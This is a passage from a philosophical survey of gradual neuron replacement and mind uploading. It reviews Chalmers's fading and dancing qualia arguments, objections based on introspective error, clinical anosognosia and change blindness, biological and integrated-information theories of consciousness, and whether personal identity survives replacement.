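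They explain the difficulty with a deliberately crude model. Suppose the brain has an introspection module that finds out what the person is feeling by sending queries to other regions. One of these, region B, normally hosts the feeling of thirst. Surgeons replace region B with a chip that engineers have successfully designed to answer queries just as region B did. The module receives its usual answer, and the person reflects carefully and concludes that they still feel thirsty. They would reach this conclusion whether or not the chip produced any feeling, because the module would receive the same answer either way.

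Introspection is more complicated than this, but the same difficulty arises on any account in which people judge their experience from signals passing between parts of the brain. If surgeons replace the part that does the introspecting, the problem is different, because it is unclear whether the person is introspecting at all.

Schneider gets little help from the view, held by some philosophers, that genuine introspection cannot be wrong because an introspective judgment contains the experience it is about. On this view, a zombie that says "I'm still conscious" is not introspecting but only making the sounds an introspecting person would make. A sceptic would then ask when in the series the introspection stopped. The small size of the steps does not help either, because, as Udell and Schwitzgebel point out, people sometimes fall into error more easily when it happens gradually.

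Schneider's 2016 reply addresses a related worry about what she calls sham qualia chips, which falsely signal to the rest of the brain that experience is present. She accepts that such chips are possible but thinks that fooling someone about their own vision would take a lot of extra engineering. She also thinks researchers would probably try to make a genuine substitute first, and would know if they had made a sham. She ends by proposing, at least half in jest, a global ban on sham chips.

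This is a reasonable response to the threat of deliberate fraud. It does not answer the objection that Udell and Schwitzgebel published five years later, because in their example nobody intends to deceive anyone. The engineers copy region B's outputs, as they would if they were trying to make a genuine substitute. Schwitzgebel had already said in 2016 that he was not sure a sham chip would be harder to make than a real one.

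Udell and Schwitzgebel do think the test could serve a more modest purpose. An uploaded person might behave normally while their new brain worked very differently inside, perhaps passing signals only forwards where the original brain had feedback. Replacing the brain gradually, with the patient introspecting throughout, might reveal a difference that outside observers would miss. Theorists who think experience depends on this intermediate level of organization could use the test to learn whether the organization had survived, but they would rely on their own theory to decide what that meant for experience.

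### Trusting Joe's reports but not Robot's

Schwitzgebel (2024) explains in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* that the same objection applies to Chalmers's argument. He numbers the systems in the series from Entity 0, who is Chalmers, to Entity N, called Robot, which is entirely silicon. Each entity has one more silicon neuron than the one before. Chalmers wants to persuade people who are undecided about whether Robot is conscious. These people must already doubt that Robot's saying "I see vivid red" is good evidence that it does, or they would not need an argument.

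Entity N−1 says the same thing as Robot and differs from it by one neuron, so it would be odd to trust its reports completely while doubting Robot's. Chalmers does not need to defend a case so close to the end, because experience would presumably have gone by then. Schwitzgebel therefore chooses two entities nearer the middle, Entity I and Entity J, which are only a few steps apart. If Robot has no experience, we can assume that Entity J has none either, but we cannot assume this about Entity I, which comes slightly earlier. Anyone who doubts Robot's reports should also doubt Entity J's. But Entity I is almost the same system as Entity J and says the same things, so it is unclear why we should be confident that Entity I is right.

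We start by trusting what the person says about their own experience at the human end of the series and doubting it at the silicon end. The series gives us no reason to extend the trust towards the silicon end rather than the doubt towards the human end. Chalmers's argument requires the trust to extend as far as the point where experience would be fading.

Chalmers could answer that Joe is conscious and thinking clearly, whereas if Robot has no experience, there is nobody there to be mistaken. This difference would restore the asymmetry if having some experience guaranteed the ability to judge it correctly. That seems roughly true of the people we know, but the undecided reader wants to find out whether it is also true of someone with a half-silicon brain.

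Schwitzgebel explains how Joe could go wrong by comparing him to someone looking at a red tree through a device that turns red light into green. Even with excellent eyesight and perfect reasoning, that person will say the tree is green. Joe's introspection likewise receives the signals that normally accompany vivid red, so he can still be wrong even though his introspection is usually reliable.

This objection weakens one reason for thinking that experience would survive, but gives no reason for thinking that it would fade. Schwitzgebel has some sympathy with Chalmers's conclusion. He has argued separately that many behaviourally sophisticated alien species probably exist, and that it would be strange luck if humans were among the few made of the right material for consciousness. He also admits that the more elegant view is that everyone in the series is conscious and reports their experience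 accurately. Elegance counts for something in choosing between possible laws of nature, so the replacement series still gives us some reason to favour Chalmers's principle. But someone who suspects that nature is inelegant on this point can accept the case of Joe without absurdity.

### Whether Joe is malfunctioning

Chalmers says that Joe suffers from no "functional pathology". Block thinks this phrase hides the disagreement. Normally, an experience of pink enables a person to judge that they are seeing pink, but Joe sees pink and insists that he sees bright red. He is functioning normally if that means only that the parts of his brain affect one another in the usual way, but his introspection has broken down if normal functioning also includes the link between experience and judgment.

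Chalmers needs the second way of counting. Block says the only apparent reason to prefer it is functionalism, the view that this causal pattern determines experience, and Chalmers cannot assume functionalism in an argument meant to support it. Chalmers might instead list the conditions known to make introspection unreliable, such as distraction and self-deception, and say that Joe has none of them. Block would then ask why Joe's condition is not on the list. He thinks we can settle what belongs on it only by investigating how experience produces judgments in real brains.

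Evidence from ordinary life does not settle whether a partly replaced person could be wrong about their own experience. As Chalmers says, rational and attentive people generally seem able to judge their experience, but we have only seen this in people whose brains have both living tissue and the usual causal organization. Their introspection might be reliable because of the organization, or because the tissue produces the experiences that the organization then leads them to report.

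Block also argues that a mistake can be possible even if it is unprecedented. He imagines texting himself that he has run out of milk. The message is good evidence that he used to have some. But if the world had come into existence a moment ago with false traces of a past, the message would be misleading, as would all other evidence about the past. We have no precedent for such massive unreliability, but that does not make it impossible.

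Chalmers uses almost the same comparison for the opposite purpose. He says we should take unnoticed changes of experience no more seriously than the idea that the world began five minutes ago. He has a point, since he claims only that such cases are very implausible. But the comparison is unfair to his opponents. Nobody has a reason to expect the world's past to be false, whereas someone who thinks experience depends on the biology of neurons has a definite reason to expect Joe to be wrong about his experience, if he is ever built.

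Block reports a further difficulty raised by the philosopher Adam Pautz. Chalmers accepts that fading qualia occur in some possible worlds, so their absence from ours can only be a contingent fact. We normally learn contingent facts by observation, and it would be strange to learn this one by reflection alone. Block thinks the point applies less to Chalmers, whose argument appeals to broadly empirical considerations, than to the philosopher Michael Tye, whose version relies more openly on what seems plausible.

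### A change of experience and an experience of change

Dancing qualia may seem harder to accept than Joe's case, because the colours change suddenly in front of someone who is paying attention. In *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument* (1998), van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima reply that there may be no change for that person to notice.

Their subject is Bob, and the switch selects either his own visual cortex or a silicon duplicate. They call him CarboBob when the original cortex is in use and SiliBob when the duplicate is. CarboBob sees a red apple, and SiliBob, by hypothesis, sees a blue one. When somebody flips the switch, the experience changes, because SiliBob's differs from the one CarboBob was having. It does not follow that either system experiences a change. They accuse Chalmers of treating a change of experience as if it were an experience of change.

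To experience the change, SiliBob would have to compare the blue apple with a memory of a red one. Van Heuveln and colleagues think that people recall a visual experience by reconstructing it with some of the mechanisms that produced it. SiliBob has to use the silicon cortex for this, so he remembers the apple as having always looked blue.

They have another argument for readers who doubt this account of memory. After the flip, SiliBob is in the same physical state he would be in if the silicon cortex had been connected all along. In that case he would sense no change. Chalmers accepts that the laws of nature tie experience to physical states, so SiliBob should sense no change after a real flip either.

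This is a good explanation of why nobody would notice the switch, but whether it removes the absurdity depends on whether there is one subject or two. If one man attends to an apple throughout and sees it first as red and then as blue, Chalmers can still say that his failure to notice is bizarre, however well we can explain it. If there are two subjects, neither has failed to notice anything. Van Heuveln and colleagues advise against trying to settle the number, because there is no agreed standard for what makes someone the same individual over time. Chalmers allows that switching half a brain might create a new person, and he relies on the switched region being small to avoid this.

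If they are right about memory, the pushbutton in Moravec's operation is less useful than it seems. A patient who presses it compares the present experience with a memory of the previous one. If the simulated layer helps reconstruct visual memories, the simulation helps produce both the present experience and the memory.

In a real brain, the two circuits might also diverge. In an unpublished draft, *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia*, Aides supposes that neurons behave partly at random. A neural circuit and its silicon twin could then soon be in different states, and switching between them might produce a sequence of signals that neither would produce alone. Aides compares this to a video made by alternating frames from two slightly different videos. Each video looks fine separately, but a viewer might notice something wrong with the combination. A person might therefore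 notice the switch after all. But this would not show that experience is different in silicon, because switching between two biological circuits that had diverged at random would produce the same mismatch between signals.

### Patients who do not know what they have lost

Some people are badly wrong about similar losses. In Anton syndrome, which usually follows damage to the visual areas at the back of the brain, patients are blind but insist that they can see. They may describe a room that is not in front of them, or blame the lighting when they walk into furniture. Chalmers discusses denial of blindness as a possible counterexample to his claim about self-knowledge, and grants that these patients probably have no visual experience.

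The "probably" matters because, if a patient's damaged brain is producing vivid imagery, the patient is right to report visual experiences and wrong only about their source. Such a patient would be hallucinating, not making Joe's mistake.

Block puts more weight on a condition that hallucination seems less likely to explain. In anosognosia for hemiplegia, people who are paralysed on one side of the body do not recognise that they are paralysed. When a doctor tells such a patient to raise the paralysed arm, the arm stays still, but the patient says it is moving, despite seeing it clearly. These patients may complain about other deficits while denying one, so they are not simply refusing to admit to illness. Block cites Aikaterini Fotopoulou and colleagues, who argue that hallucination is probably not the cause. If so, a patient may be experiencing a motionless arm while claiming that it is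 moving.

Block is cautious about this evidence. He has watched quite a few videos of these patients, and nobody in them asks the patient, during the attempt, whether they are having the experience of moving their arm. The videos show that the patients are wrong about the arm, but not that they are wrong about their experience of it.

Chalmers answers that the patients in such cases are not rationally intact. Once the mechanisms that form a person's beliefs are damaged, he says, the person might believe anything, including that they are Napoleon. Joe is different, because he reasons as well as anyone and shows none of the confabulation that accompanies blindness denial. Block concedes that the paralysed patients have a serious failure of rationality, since they try to walk and fall over because they do not know that one leg is paralysed. But he sees no reason why every breakdown between experience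 and judgment should involve a failure of reasoning. Reasoning and perception are different processes, and in Joe the connection between them might fail while each otherwise worked normally.

Other people can also see the patients' errors. A blind patient bumps into things and a paralysed one falls, so families and doctors can tell that something is wrong even when the patient cannot. Joe, by contrast, catches every ball that the original person would have caught. The clinical cases show that sincerity and confidence are poor evidence that nothing has gone missing, but they do not show that experience can disappear while all of a person's abilities remain.

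Cases like Anton syndrome may be a better guide than Joe to what could go wrong in a real operation. Real chips would probably be imperfect. If they impaired both a patient's vision and the patient's ability to monitor it, the patient might, as in Anton syndrome, not notice the loss and happily continue with the procedure. Someone else would have to test whether they could still see.

### Changes that healthy people miss

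Chalmers cannot explain every failure to notice by pointing to brain damage. In a 1998 experiment by the psychologists Daniel Simons and Daniel Levin, a stranger stopped pedestrians on a university campus to ask for directions. While they talked, two people carried a door between them, and a different person took the stranger's place behind it. About half of the pedestrians went on giving directions without noticing the switch. Psychologists call this change blindness and have found it with many kinds of pictures and scenes.

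These people were healthy and rational, and they were looking at the person they were talking to. Perhaps their visual experience changed considerably when the new face appeared, and they missed the change. Or perhaps they had never experienced the first face in much detail, so their experience changed very little. The second explanation fits Chalmers's claim about noticing better, but it is a problem for his broader claim about self-knowledge, because many people would say that they see a face in front of them in rich detail.

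People disagree about how rich their experience is. Some say that at any moment they experience a whole detailed scene, along with sounds and the feel of their shoes, while others say they experience only the few things they are attending to. Unless their experiences differ that much, at least one group is wrong about something basic, and no illness explains the error. Schwitzgebel has argued that introspection is highly unreliable even in ordinary people, although he does not rely on this in his objection to Chalmers.

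Chalmers limits his claim to people who are paying attention, so some of the experiments don't count against it. The pedestrians were probably paying more attention to the conversation and the map in their heads than to the stranger's features, and the door interrupted their view. Schwitzgebel gives an everyday example that is closer to dancing qualia. You look at a patch of maroon, blink, and then experience a slightly different shade without noticing, because your memory for colour is not precise enough to register the difference. He admits that a change from red to a different colour is much larger, but he thinks the failure to notice it could have a similar explanation, since a person whose introspective machinery had been switched would have no memory suited to detecting the change.

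Joe's case is more extreme than any of these because he can't be shown his mistake. Someone who misses a change in an experiment can usually see it once the experimenter points it out, and a person can tell two shades of maroon apart when they are side by side. But if a doctor told Joe that his colours had faded and showed him the brightest red available, he would look carefully, compare it with everything he remembered, and say the doctor was mistaken.

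## Theories on which the material of the brain matters

Block and Schwitzgebel answer Chalmers by accepting that a half-replaced person like Joe might be wrong about his own experience. People who think only living brain tissue can produce experience do not have to accept this. Mogensen shows how they could agree with Chalmers that no rational, conscious person would be so badly mistaken, and still hold that the all-silicon patient at the end of the series feels nothing.

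### Mogensen's argument from vagueness

Mogensen starts from a biological theory on which an experience is a certain kind of activity in neural tissue. He compares this to water being H₂O. A liquid made of something else might be clear and drinkable, but it would not be water. On this theory, a silicon system could likewise have the right pattern of activity but no experience, because the pattern would not be in neurons.

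He adds that a whole experience, such as watching a basketball game with all its colours and noise, is a single pattern, and that a different experience would be a different pattern. Each pattern spans the brain. This fits evidence, summarised by the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, that conscious experience involves synchronised activity across distant groups of neurons. Dehaene, however, sees no reason why a simulated brain could not be conscious.

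Replacing neurons with perfect chips changes the material that carries the brain's pattern of activity, but not the pattern itself. So the patient never takes on the pattern for pale colours or a muffled crowd. If the patient's head contains any brain-wide pattern of neural activity, it is the original one. But it becomes unclear whether activity shared between neurons and chips still counts as neural, because nothing settles exactly how much of it must take place in living cells.

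Mogensen illustrates this with a bronze statue of Aristotle. Aristotle's admirers replace the bronze with gold, one tiny piece at a time, keeping the statue's shape. At some stage it is indeterminate whether a bronze of Aristotle stands on the pedestal, but there is never a bronze of anyone else. Similarly, midway through neuron replacement, it is indeterminate whether the patient has the original vivid experience, but the patient definitely has no other. It is therefore indeterminate whether the patient has any experience at all.

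"Indeterminate" here means neither true nor false, rather than unknown. Many philosophers think that vague words produce such truth-value gaps. If a man's hair is thinning, for example, "he is bald" might be neither true nor false. Supervaluationism makes this more exact by using sharpenings, which are all the reasonable ways of giving a vague word a precise boundary. A statement is true if it is true on every sharpening, false if it is false on every sharpening, and otherwise neither. Some versions add that a statement is closer to the truth the more sharpenings make it true.

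Suppose, for illustration, that "neural activity" can reasonably be made precise in forty ways. The most lenient requires 31 percent of the active cells to be living, the next 32 percent, and so on up to 70 percent.

| Living share of the brain | Sharpenings on which the activity is neural | "The patient has the original experience" | "The patient has a different experience" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 of 40 | True | False |
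| 60% | 30 of 40 | Neither | False |
| 40% | 10 of 40 | Neither | False |
| 10% | 0 of 40 | False | False |

The statement "the patient has the experience at 60 percent and lacks it at 59" is true on only one sharpening, the one that puts the boundary at 60, so it is not true overall. The same holds for every other step. We therefore cannot truly say of any particular step that it ended the experience, and in this sense there is no sudden loss. The experience also does not fade in the way Chalmers describes, because the patient never sees tepid pink instead of red; only the number of sharpenings on which the patient is conscious declines.

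Joe is then no longer a counterexample to Chalmers's claim about self-knowledge, because the claim is about conscious people and it is not true that Joe is one. Joe may still say that he is definitely conscious, but he would be wrong. Mogensen does not find this troubling, because anyone who rejects Chalmers's principle already expects Robot to make the same mistake. We also have no uncontroversial examples of borderline consciousness that could show us how reliable such a person would be.

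Under this solution, the statement "there is a step at which the experience ends" is true because it is true on all forty sharpenings, each of which puts the end at some step. But it is not true of any particular step that the experience ends there. Readers who find this hard to accept may suspect that the solution only redescribes sudden loss.

### If there is a sharp boundary after all

Mogensen has a second answer for these readers and for epistemicists, who think vague words have exact boundaries that we cannot discover. On the epistemicist view, replacing one particular neuron ends the patient's vivid experience.

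To make this less absurd, Mogensen imagines writing a sentence about someone's bright yellow socks again and again, pressing less hard each time. The writing fades until nothing is left, but every version describes equally bright socks. Similarly, whatever carries an experience might degrade while the scene it represents stays vivid to the end. Mogensen adds that when people try to attend to their own experience, they mostly notice what it represents. Someone looking at the sky notices the blue of the sky, not a separate blue in the mind. A patient with a degraded experience of bright uniforms would therefore have little chance of noticing anything wrong, and their failure to notice would not be baffling.

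The comparison explains how an experience could stay vivid and then stop. But faint writing is physically weaker than dark writing, whereas the chips pass on signals as strongly as the neurons did. The brain "degrades" only in the sense that less of it is living tissue, so the comparison will mainly persuade people who already think living tissue matters.

### The two assumptions

Mogensen's reply works only if consciousness can have borderline cases, which many philosophers, including Chalmers and Searle, deny. Mogensen answers that humans evolved from single cells by small steps, which makes it hard to believe in a sharp line between the last unconscious organism and the first conscious one. He also notes that "brain activity" is obviously vague. Anyone who thinks consciousness is brain activity therefore has good reason to expect borderline cases, and an opponent who denies them without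 argument comes close to assuming that the biological theory is false.

The other assumption, holism, is easier to deny. It says that the parts of an experience are conscious only as parts of the whole. This matters if surgeons replace all the neurons that handle vision before any others. If the remaining neurons could produce experiences of sounds and headaches by themselves, Joe would still hear the crowd but would have no visual experience, while insisting that he could see. Chalmers's objection would then apply in full. Mogensen needs holism to avoid this result. Under holism, Joe has the entire original experience, including the colours, if the whole pattern still counts as neural, and none of it otherwise.

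This result is surprising for a biological theory, because Joe might see perfectly well with visual areas that contained no living neurons. It does not imply that people blinded by brain damage can see, because their brain-wide pattern lacks the visual information that Joe's still includes.

Someone could reject holism by following the neuroscientist Victor Lamme, who thinks local feedback at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience. But activity there may never reach the processes people use to report what they see. If Lamme is right, healthy people may have experiences they cannot report, which undermines Chalmers's claim about self-knowledge. Chalmers accepts holism, with some caveats, so he cannot easily respond by rejecting it. Mogensen allows that there may be other grounds for rejecting holism, and cites an argument by Geoffrey Lee that does not depend on a local theory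 such as Lamme's.

Mogensen's reply shows that people who believe experience requires neurons can resist Chalmers's argument without giving up their trust in introspection, but it gives no evidence that they are right. If they were, the patient would definitely have no experience by the end of the operation, and nobody could have said when to stop.

### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a property of how a system's parts affect one another. On this theory, consciousness does not require living tissue, but it depends heavily on the system's physical wiring. *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (Moon and Pae, 2018) explains how theorists calculate this property.

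In a set of connected parts that can each be on or off, the current state makes some past and future states more likely than others. The more it narrows the possibilities, the more information the set contains about itself. To measure how much of this information is integrated, the theorist divides the set in every possible way and picks the division that loses the least information. This loss is the set's integrated information, written Φ and pronounced "phi". Separating the thousands of light sensors in a digital camera loses almost nothing because they hardly affect one another, but separating the parts of a brain would lose a great deal.

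This measure, Φ, is zero for any system in which signals only move forwards, even if the system produces the same outputs as one with feedback loops. Two systems can therefore behave alike while only one is conscious.

Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch apply this to simulated brains in *Consciousness: Here, There but Not Everywhere* (2014). A computer that simulates a giant star does not bend space-time around itself, and they think a computer that simulates a brain would not be conscious either. The computer, as a physical object, can have some Φ of its own. But each of its components interacts directly with only a few others, so they suspect it would break down into many tiny systems with very low Φ, whatever program it ran.

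According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), which defends the theory, a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's would be conscious in the same sense as we are. The theory thus distinguishes two kinds of gradual uploading that Chalmers treats alike. A patient whose neurons were each replaced by a chip, with the chips physically connected as the neurons had been, might stay conscious, but a patient in Moravec's operation, where a program on an ordinary computer takes over layer by layer, probably would not. No test of behaviour could reveal the difference, so a patient who believed the theory would need to know what hardware the surgeon planned to use.

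### Gradually replacing Giulio Tononi

In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, Shanahan (2015) imagines performing the second kind of replacement on Tononi without his knowledge. Tiny robots send each neuron's signals to an outside computer, which simulates the neuron and returns the result. The computer also takes over the connections between simulated neurons, so the physical feedback loops gradually disappear. The process ends with what Shanahan calls Twin Tononi, who behaves exactly as Tononi would have and so still defends integrated information theory and insists that he is conscious.

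Someone then shows the twin a scan of what is happening in his head. He can refuse to believe it, accept that he is not conscious, or give up the view that a simulated brain has no experience. Refusing to believe good evidence would reflect badly on him. Tononi and Koch have written that their own consciousness is the one thing they are certain of, and the twin has the same dispositions, so Shanahan expects him to choose the third option. The original Tononi would then have to say that the twin was wrong about being conscious, although both would express the same certainty for the same functional reasons.

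The twin's change of mind does not refute the theory, because he would react this way even if he felt nothing. But Shanahan uses the case to raise a harder question about self-knowledge. A machine that could calculate its own Φ might correctly report a high value, while a digital copy running the same calculation on its own hardware would correctly report a low one. People do not find out that they are conscious by calculating Φ, and their Φ plays no part in causing them to say that they are. It is therefore unclear why Tononi's certainty should count for more than his twin's. Tononi could reply that his experience justifies his certainty directly, whatever causes his words, but his twin would give the same reply.

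To test how seriously anyone could take the theory, Shanahan imagines offering Tononi $10,000 to let surgeons turn him into his twin, torture the twin, erase the memory and then restore his biological neurons. If the theory is right, Tononi gets the money and nobody suffers, but Shanahan doubts that even its most dedicated supporter would agree. Refusing wouldn't show that a supporter doesn't take the theory seriously, though. A person who was 95 percent sure of it could still reasonably refuse a one-in-twenty chance of torture.

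In *The Problem with Phi*, Cerullo (2015) objects that integrated information theory is open to both of Chalmers's arguments, fading qualia and dancing qualia. He imagines replacing neurons with small devices that deliver signals in the brain and take instructions by radio from a computer whose program only passes information forwards. The theory implies that this hybrid has no Φ, its measure of integrated information, so the patient's experience must fade or vanish while function stays the same. If surgeons can switch back to the neurons, they can interrupt the patient's experience at any point. Cerullo thinks this is especially damaging because Tononi treats the unity of experience as an axiom.

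Cerullo supposes that a patient whose experience was fading would notice but be unable to report it. Searle describes such a patient, who is horrified, but Chalmers denies that one could exist. Without Cerullo's supposition, the objection depends on Chalmers's disputed claim about self-knowledge. Supporters of the theory have also already accepted much of the difficulty that the objection raises. As Moon and Pae point out, the theory allows for unconscious beings functionally identical to us, which makes it hard to explain what consciousness does or why it evolved.

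Mogensen's solution would not help integrated information theorists much. On his account, the patient has either all of the original experience or none, and it is vague which. But Shanahan expects Φ, the theory's measure of consciousness, to fall gradually as the computer takes over. That would put the patient in the position of Chalmers's Joe, whose experience fades without his noticing.

Some objections to integrated information theory are unrelated to neuron replacement. Cerullo reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described a simple grid of logic gates whose Φ grows with its size and could exceed a human brain's. Tononi accepted this result and was willing to call such a grid conscious. Cerullo also invents a deliberately trivial rival theory, on which consciousness is information travelling in loops. The rival explains just as well as integrated information theory why removing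 the cerebellum hardly affects consciousness, and why cutting the connection between the brain's hemispheres seems to produce two conscious systems.

### Whether anything else can do a neuron's job

Mogensen and Tononi both allow that artificial parts could do everything the neurons did. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel distinguishes this kind of view from the claim that computers could not do the same things. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith defends that claim in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016). He thinks silicon would not do everything a neuron does.

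Inside a living cell, water molecules strike every larger molecule trillions of times per second. The cell works by nudging this random motion in useful directions. In a neuron, the chemistry that keeps the cell alive is also involved in processing information. Neurons also change as a result of their own activity and do not respond to the same stimulus the same way twice. Engineers, by contrast, design computers to change as little as possible through use, except where a program specifies a change.

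Rosa Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, uses neuroscience to argue that brain activity involves much more than neurons firing. Chemical messengers such as nitric oxide diffuse through the tissue without crossing a synapse, the junction between two neurons. Glial cells called astrocytes help regulate synapses, and in fruit flies they directly control some behaviour, including startle responses. Cao also counts a neuron's internal changes as part of its output, because they affect how it responds next time. A chip that copied only the pattern of firing would leave all of this out.

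A more powerful chip might calculate the missing effects, but simulating the interaction of two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computation. Cao concludes that a process can be computable in theory and still be impossible to simulate in the time and space available. This is a more serious difficulty for gradual uploading than for a slow simulation in a warehouse, because a replacement neuron has to keep up with its living neighbours and fit among them.

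In a later talk, *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* (2023), Godfrey-Smith questions whether the idea of a perfect functional duplicate makes sense. Two systems can be alike in a coarse description but differ in a finer one. If one responds a millisecond later, or lifts its arm a millimetre higher, its function is slightly different. He therefore rejects the assumption that Joe behaves just like the original person. As chips replace neurons, both the brain's workings and the patient's behaviour will drift from what they would have been. A surgeon who switched between a neural circuit and its silicon counterpart would also cause some change, though it might be very small.

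Chalmers answered that neurons are noisy. The same neuron might fire slightly earlier or later on different occasions, so a chip is good enough if its output falls within the neuron's normal range. Godfrey-Smith replied that this works for a single operation, but a living brain keeps changing itself, so small differences compound over time. How large they would become has to be measured. Even large differences might not affect experience. Tiredness presumably alters a person's timing by more than a millisecond, and tired people are still conscious. Godfrey-Smith accepts that his argument only removes a reason for thinking that biological details don't matter, and does not show that they do.

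As Cao notes, none of this contradicts Chalmers's principle, which concerns only functional isomorphs. If no silicon brain can be an isomorph of a living one, the principle is trivially true of such pairs because none of them meets its condition. It might still apply to other systems, such as two computers built from different materials.

Godfrey-Smith also conjectures that experience depends on a combination of signals between individual cells and rhythms that spread across whole regions of the brain. He describes an experiment in which Martyna Grabowska and colleagues showed flies two objects that flickered at different rates. The flies usually attended to the larger one. When the researchers activated a reward circuit to make the smaller object more attractive, the flies attended to it more often, and rhythms in their brains synchronized with its flicker. Such rhythms depend partly on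 electrical changes too weak to make a neuron fire, so a chip that copied only firing might not sustain them.

This connects the rhythms with attention, at least in flies, but it does not show that they produce experience. A better chip might also reproduce the rhythms. Godfrey-Smith allows that a conscious artificial system might not need to be alive or made of the same materials as we are, but he thinks its hardware would have to be much more like a nervous system than present-day computers are.

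*Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness* (2026) replies to Godfrey-Smith, Cao and Block with Schwitzgebel's argument that it would be strange luck if, among a thousand or more sophisticated species in the universe, only those built like us were conscious. This is a good reason to doubt that experience requires the particular chemistry of human neurons. It is less helpful to someone whose neurons will be replaced with silicon chips, because the aliens would presumably be living things that maintain themselves, and chips might not do so.

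### Life and mortal computation

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth denies that computation is enough for consciousness, which he argues depends on our nature as living organisms. If he is right, chips that matched every signal in the brain might still leave the patient without experience. Kleiner objects in a commentary, *Defining Biological Naturalism*, that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. In that case, an engineer might be able to give them to an artificial neuron.

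Wang (2026), in *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation*, applies a related idea, mortal computation, directly to neuron replacement. A mortal computation depends on particular hardware and ends when that hardware fails, whereas an ordinary program is "immortal" because it can move to another machine if the first one breaks. Wang takes three features of mortal computation from earlier work by Alexander Ororbia and Karl Friston. It needs a constant supply of energy to keep its structure, it relies on settings that its hardware has acquired through its own history, and it decays irreversibly.

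Wang argues that consciousness uses energy, since the brain uses much less in deep anaesthesia or coma. He also argues that every experience belongs to one particular subject, and that consciousness is fragile and eventually ends. He concludes that chips might match a neuron's electrical signals for a while but could not maintain the long-term regulation that experience needs.

These parallels are not strong evidence. A less active brain would use less energy on almost any theory, and computers also consume power and wear out. The claim about settings is stronger, because a neuron's behaviour may depend on physical peculiarities that no general design would capture. But Moravec's surgeon tunes each simulation to the patient's own tissue, so Wang would need to show that no amount of tuning could be enough.

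Wang answers the obvious objection that our brains constantly replace their own material without ending our consciousness. In ordinary metabolism, he says, the living system repairs itself and maintains its own regulation. In uploading, engineers replace that regulation with an outside mechanism, and the damage accumulates however slowly they work. This difference is real, but it matters to experience only if Wang is right that experience depends on self-repair.

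Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position: Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*, treat experience as fundamental to reality. On their view, a living body that continually produces and maintains itself is what an individual subject looks like from outside. They think the brain's metabolism keeps one subject's consciousness separate from the rest, but that the brain does not generate consciousness. They grant that a chip could copy a neuron's function perfectly, but think each replacement would still remove part of the subject. They suggest that the patient's thoughts might feel increasingly mechanical or foreign, as in depersonalization (feeling detached from oneself), until only "a speaking automaton" was left.

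Their evidence comes from artificial limbs. Between 90 and 98 percent of amputees feel a vivid phantom limb, and one prosthesis user compared wearing one to attaching something dead to a living body. Surgeons can make a prosthesis work and feel more like a natural limb by rerouting the patient's remaining nerves. But an artificial limb does not send the brain the signals the old limb sent, which may be why it feels foreign. The evidence therefore concerns imperfect replacements in people who can report that something feels wrong.

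Bekkers and Ciaunica say that their view is testable, and that it would count against the view if a patient behaved and described themselves the same way after full replacement with silicon. Yet they also predict that behaviour will stay the same while experience fades. The patient would then give the same report whether the view was true or false, so the report would be no more informative than the one in Chalmers's switching experiment.

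## The case that the same person survives gradual replacement

Even if silicon can support experience and a patient's experience stays the same throughout the replacement, the patient might not survive it. A molecule-for-molecule twin would have the same kind of experience and still be someone else. Chalmers thinks the case for survival is much stronger with gradual replacement than with copying. He would hesitate to let anyone destroy his brain and rebuild it from a scan, but he is reasonably confident that a person could survive gradual uploading. He would happily choose it over keeping an increasingly slow biological brain.

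### Dave's hundred months

His main argument is about a man called Dave. Each month, surgeons replace 1 percent of Dave's brain with a silicon circuit that is functionally isomorphic to the tissue it replaces. After 100 months, no tissue is left. Daveₙ is the person after n months, so Dave₀ is Dave before the first operation.

1. For every n from 0 to 99, Daveₙ₊₁ is identical to Daveₙ.
2. If that is so, then Dave₁₀₀ is identical to Dave.
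3. Therefore, Dave₁₀₀ is identical to Dave.

"Identical" here means numerically identical. Premise 2 then follows from the rule that if a = b and b = c, then a = c. Wiley and Koene doubt that this rule applies easily to people, because an old man may remember nothing of his childhood. But a chain of overlapping memories can still link him to the child he was, so his forgetting is not a good reason to reject the rule. The procedure also wouldn't make Dave₁₀₀ forget anything that Dave would have remembered eight years later without it.

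Premise 1 is the one to attack, but rejecting it means accepting that changing 1 percent of a brain can replace one person with another, which is hard to believe. If someone does believe it, Chalmers reduces the step to a single neuron or less, as he did when arguing about experience. The opponent then has to say that replacing one neuron can kill a person. If so, the ordinary death of brain cells might also be killing us without our knowing it.

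A more promising objection is that the new parts are of the wrong kind. Goldwater (2021) notes in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that philosophers usually assume a thing can replace its parts only with others of the same type. A river can exchange all its water molecules, but it has to consist of water. This rule may hold for rivers, but it is too strict for many other things. A wooden boat can get a fibreglass hull panel, and a person can get a metal hip. Perhaps we should not call the final object in Dave's head a brain, but Weber regards that as a question about words and is willing to call it "mental hardware".

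An opponent can also grant that no single month kills Dave and still reject the conclusion, by holding that survival comes in degrees. Dave would then survive to a large degree as the person a month later, to a smaller degree as the person a year later, and perhaps hardly at all as Dave₁₀₀, so the procedure would kill him slowly. Premise 1 would be slightly wrong at every step, and the errors would add up, as in the argument about the heap of sand.

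Chalmers accepts that someone could say Dave is slowly dying, but sees no reason to think this rather than that Dave exists throughout. A shrinking heap loses grains, but Dave's memories, character and experience do not decline at all. Only his share of original tissue does, so the slow-death reply will appeal mainly to people who already think that this tissue is part of what makes him Dave.

Chalmers warns these people that the matter in our brains also changes over the years, which might mean that we are all slowly dying in the same sense. They can answer that ordinary turnover changes the molecules in a neuron but leaves the cell in place. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, points out that the body gradually replaces its other cells and might have replaced brain cells too. If it had, we would presumably still say that our brains last, just as we say that our bodies do.

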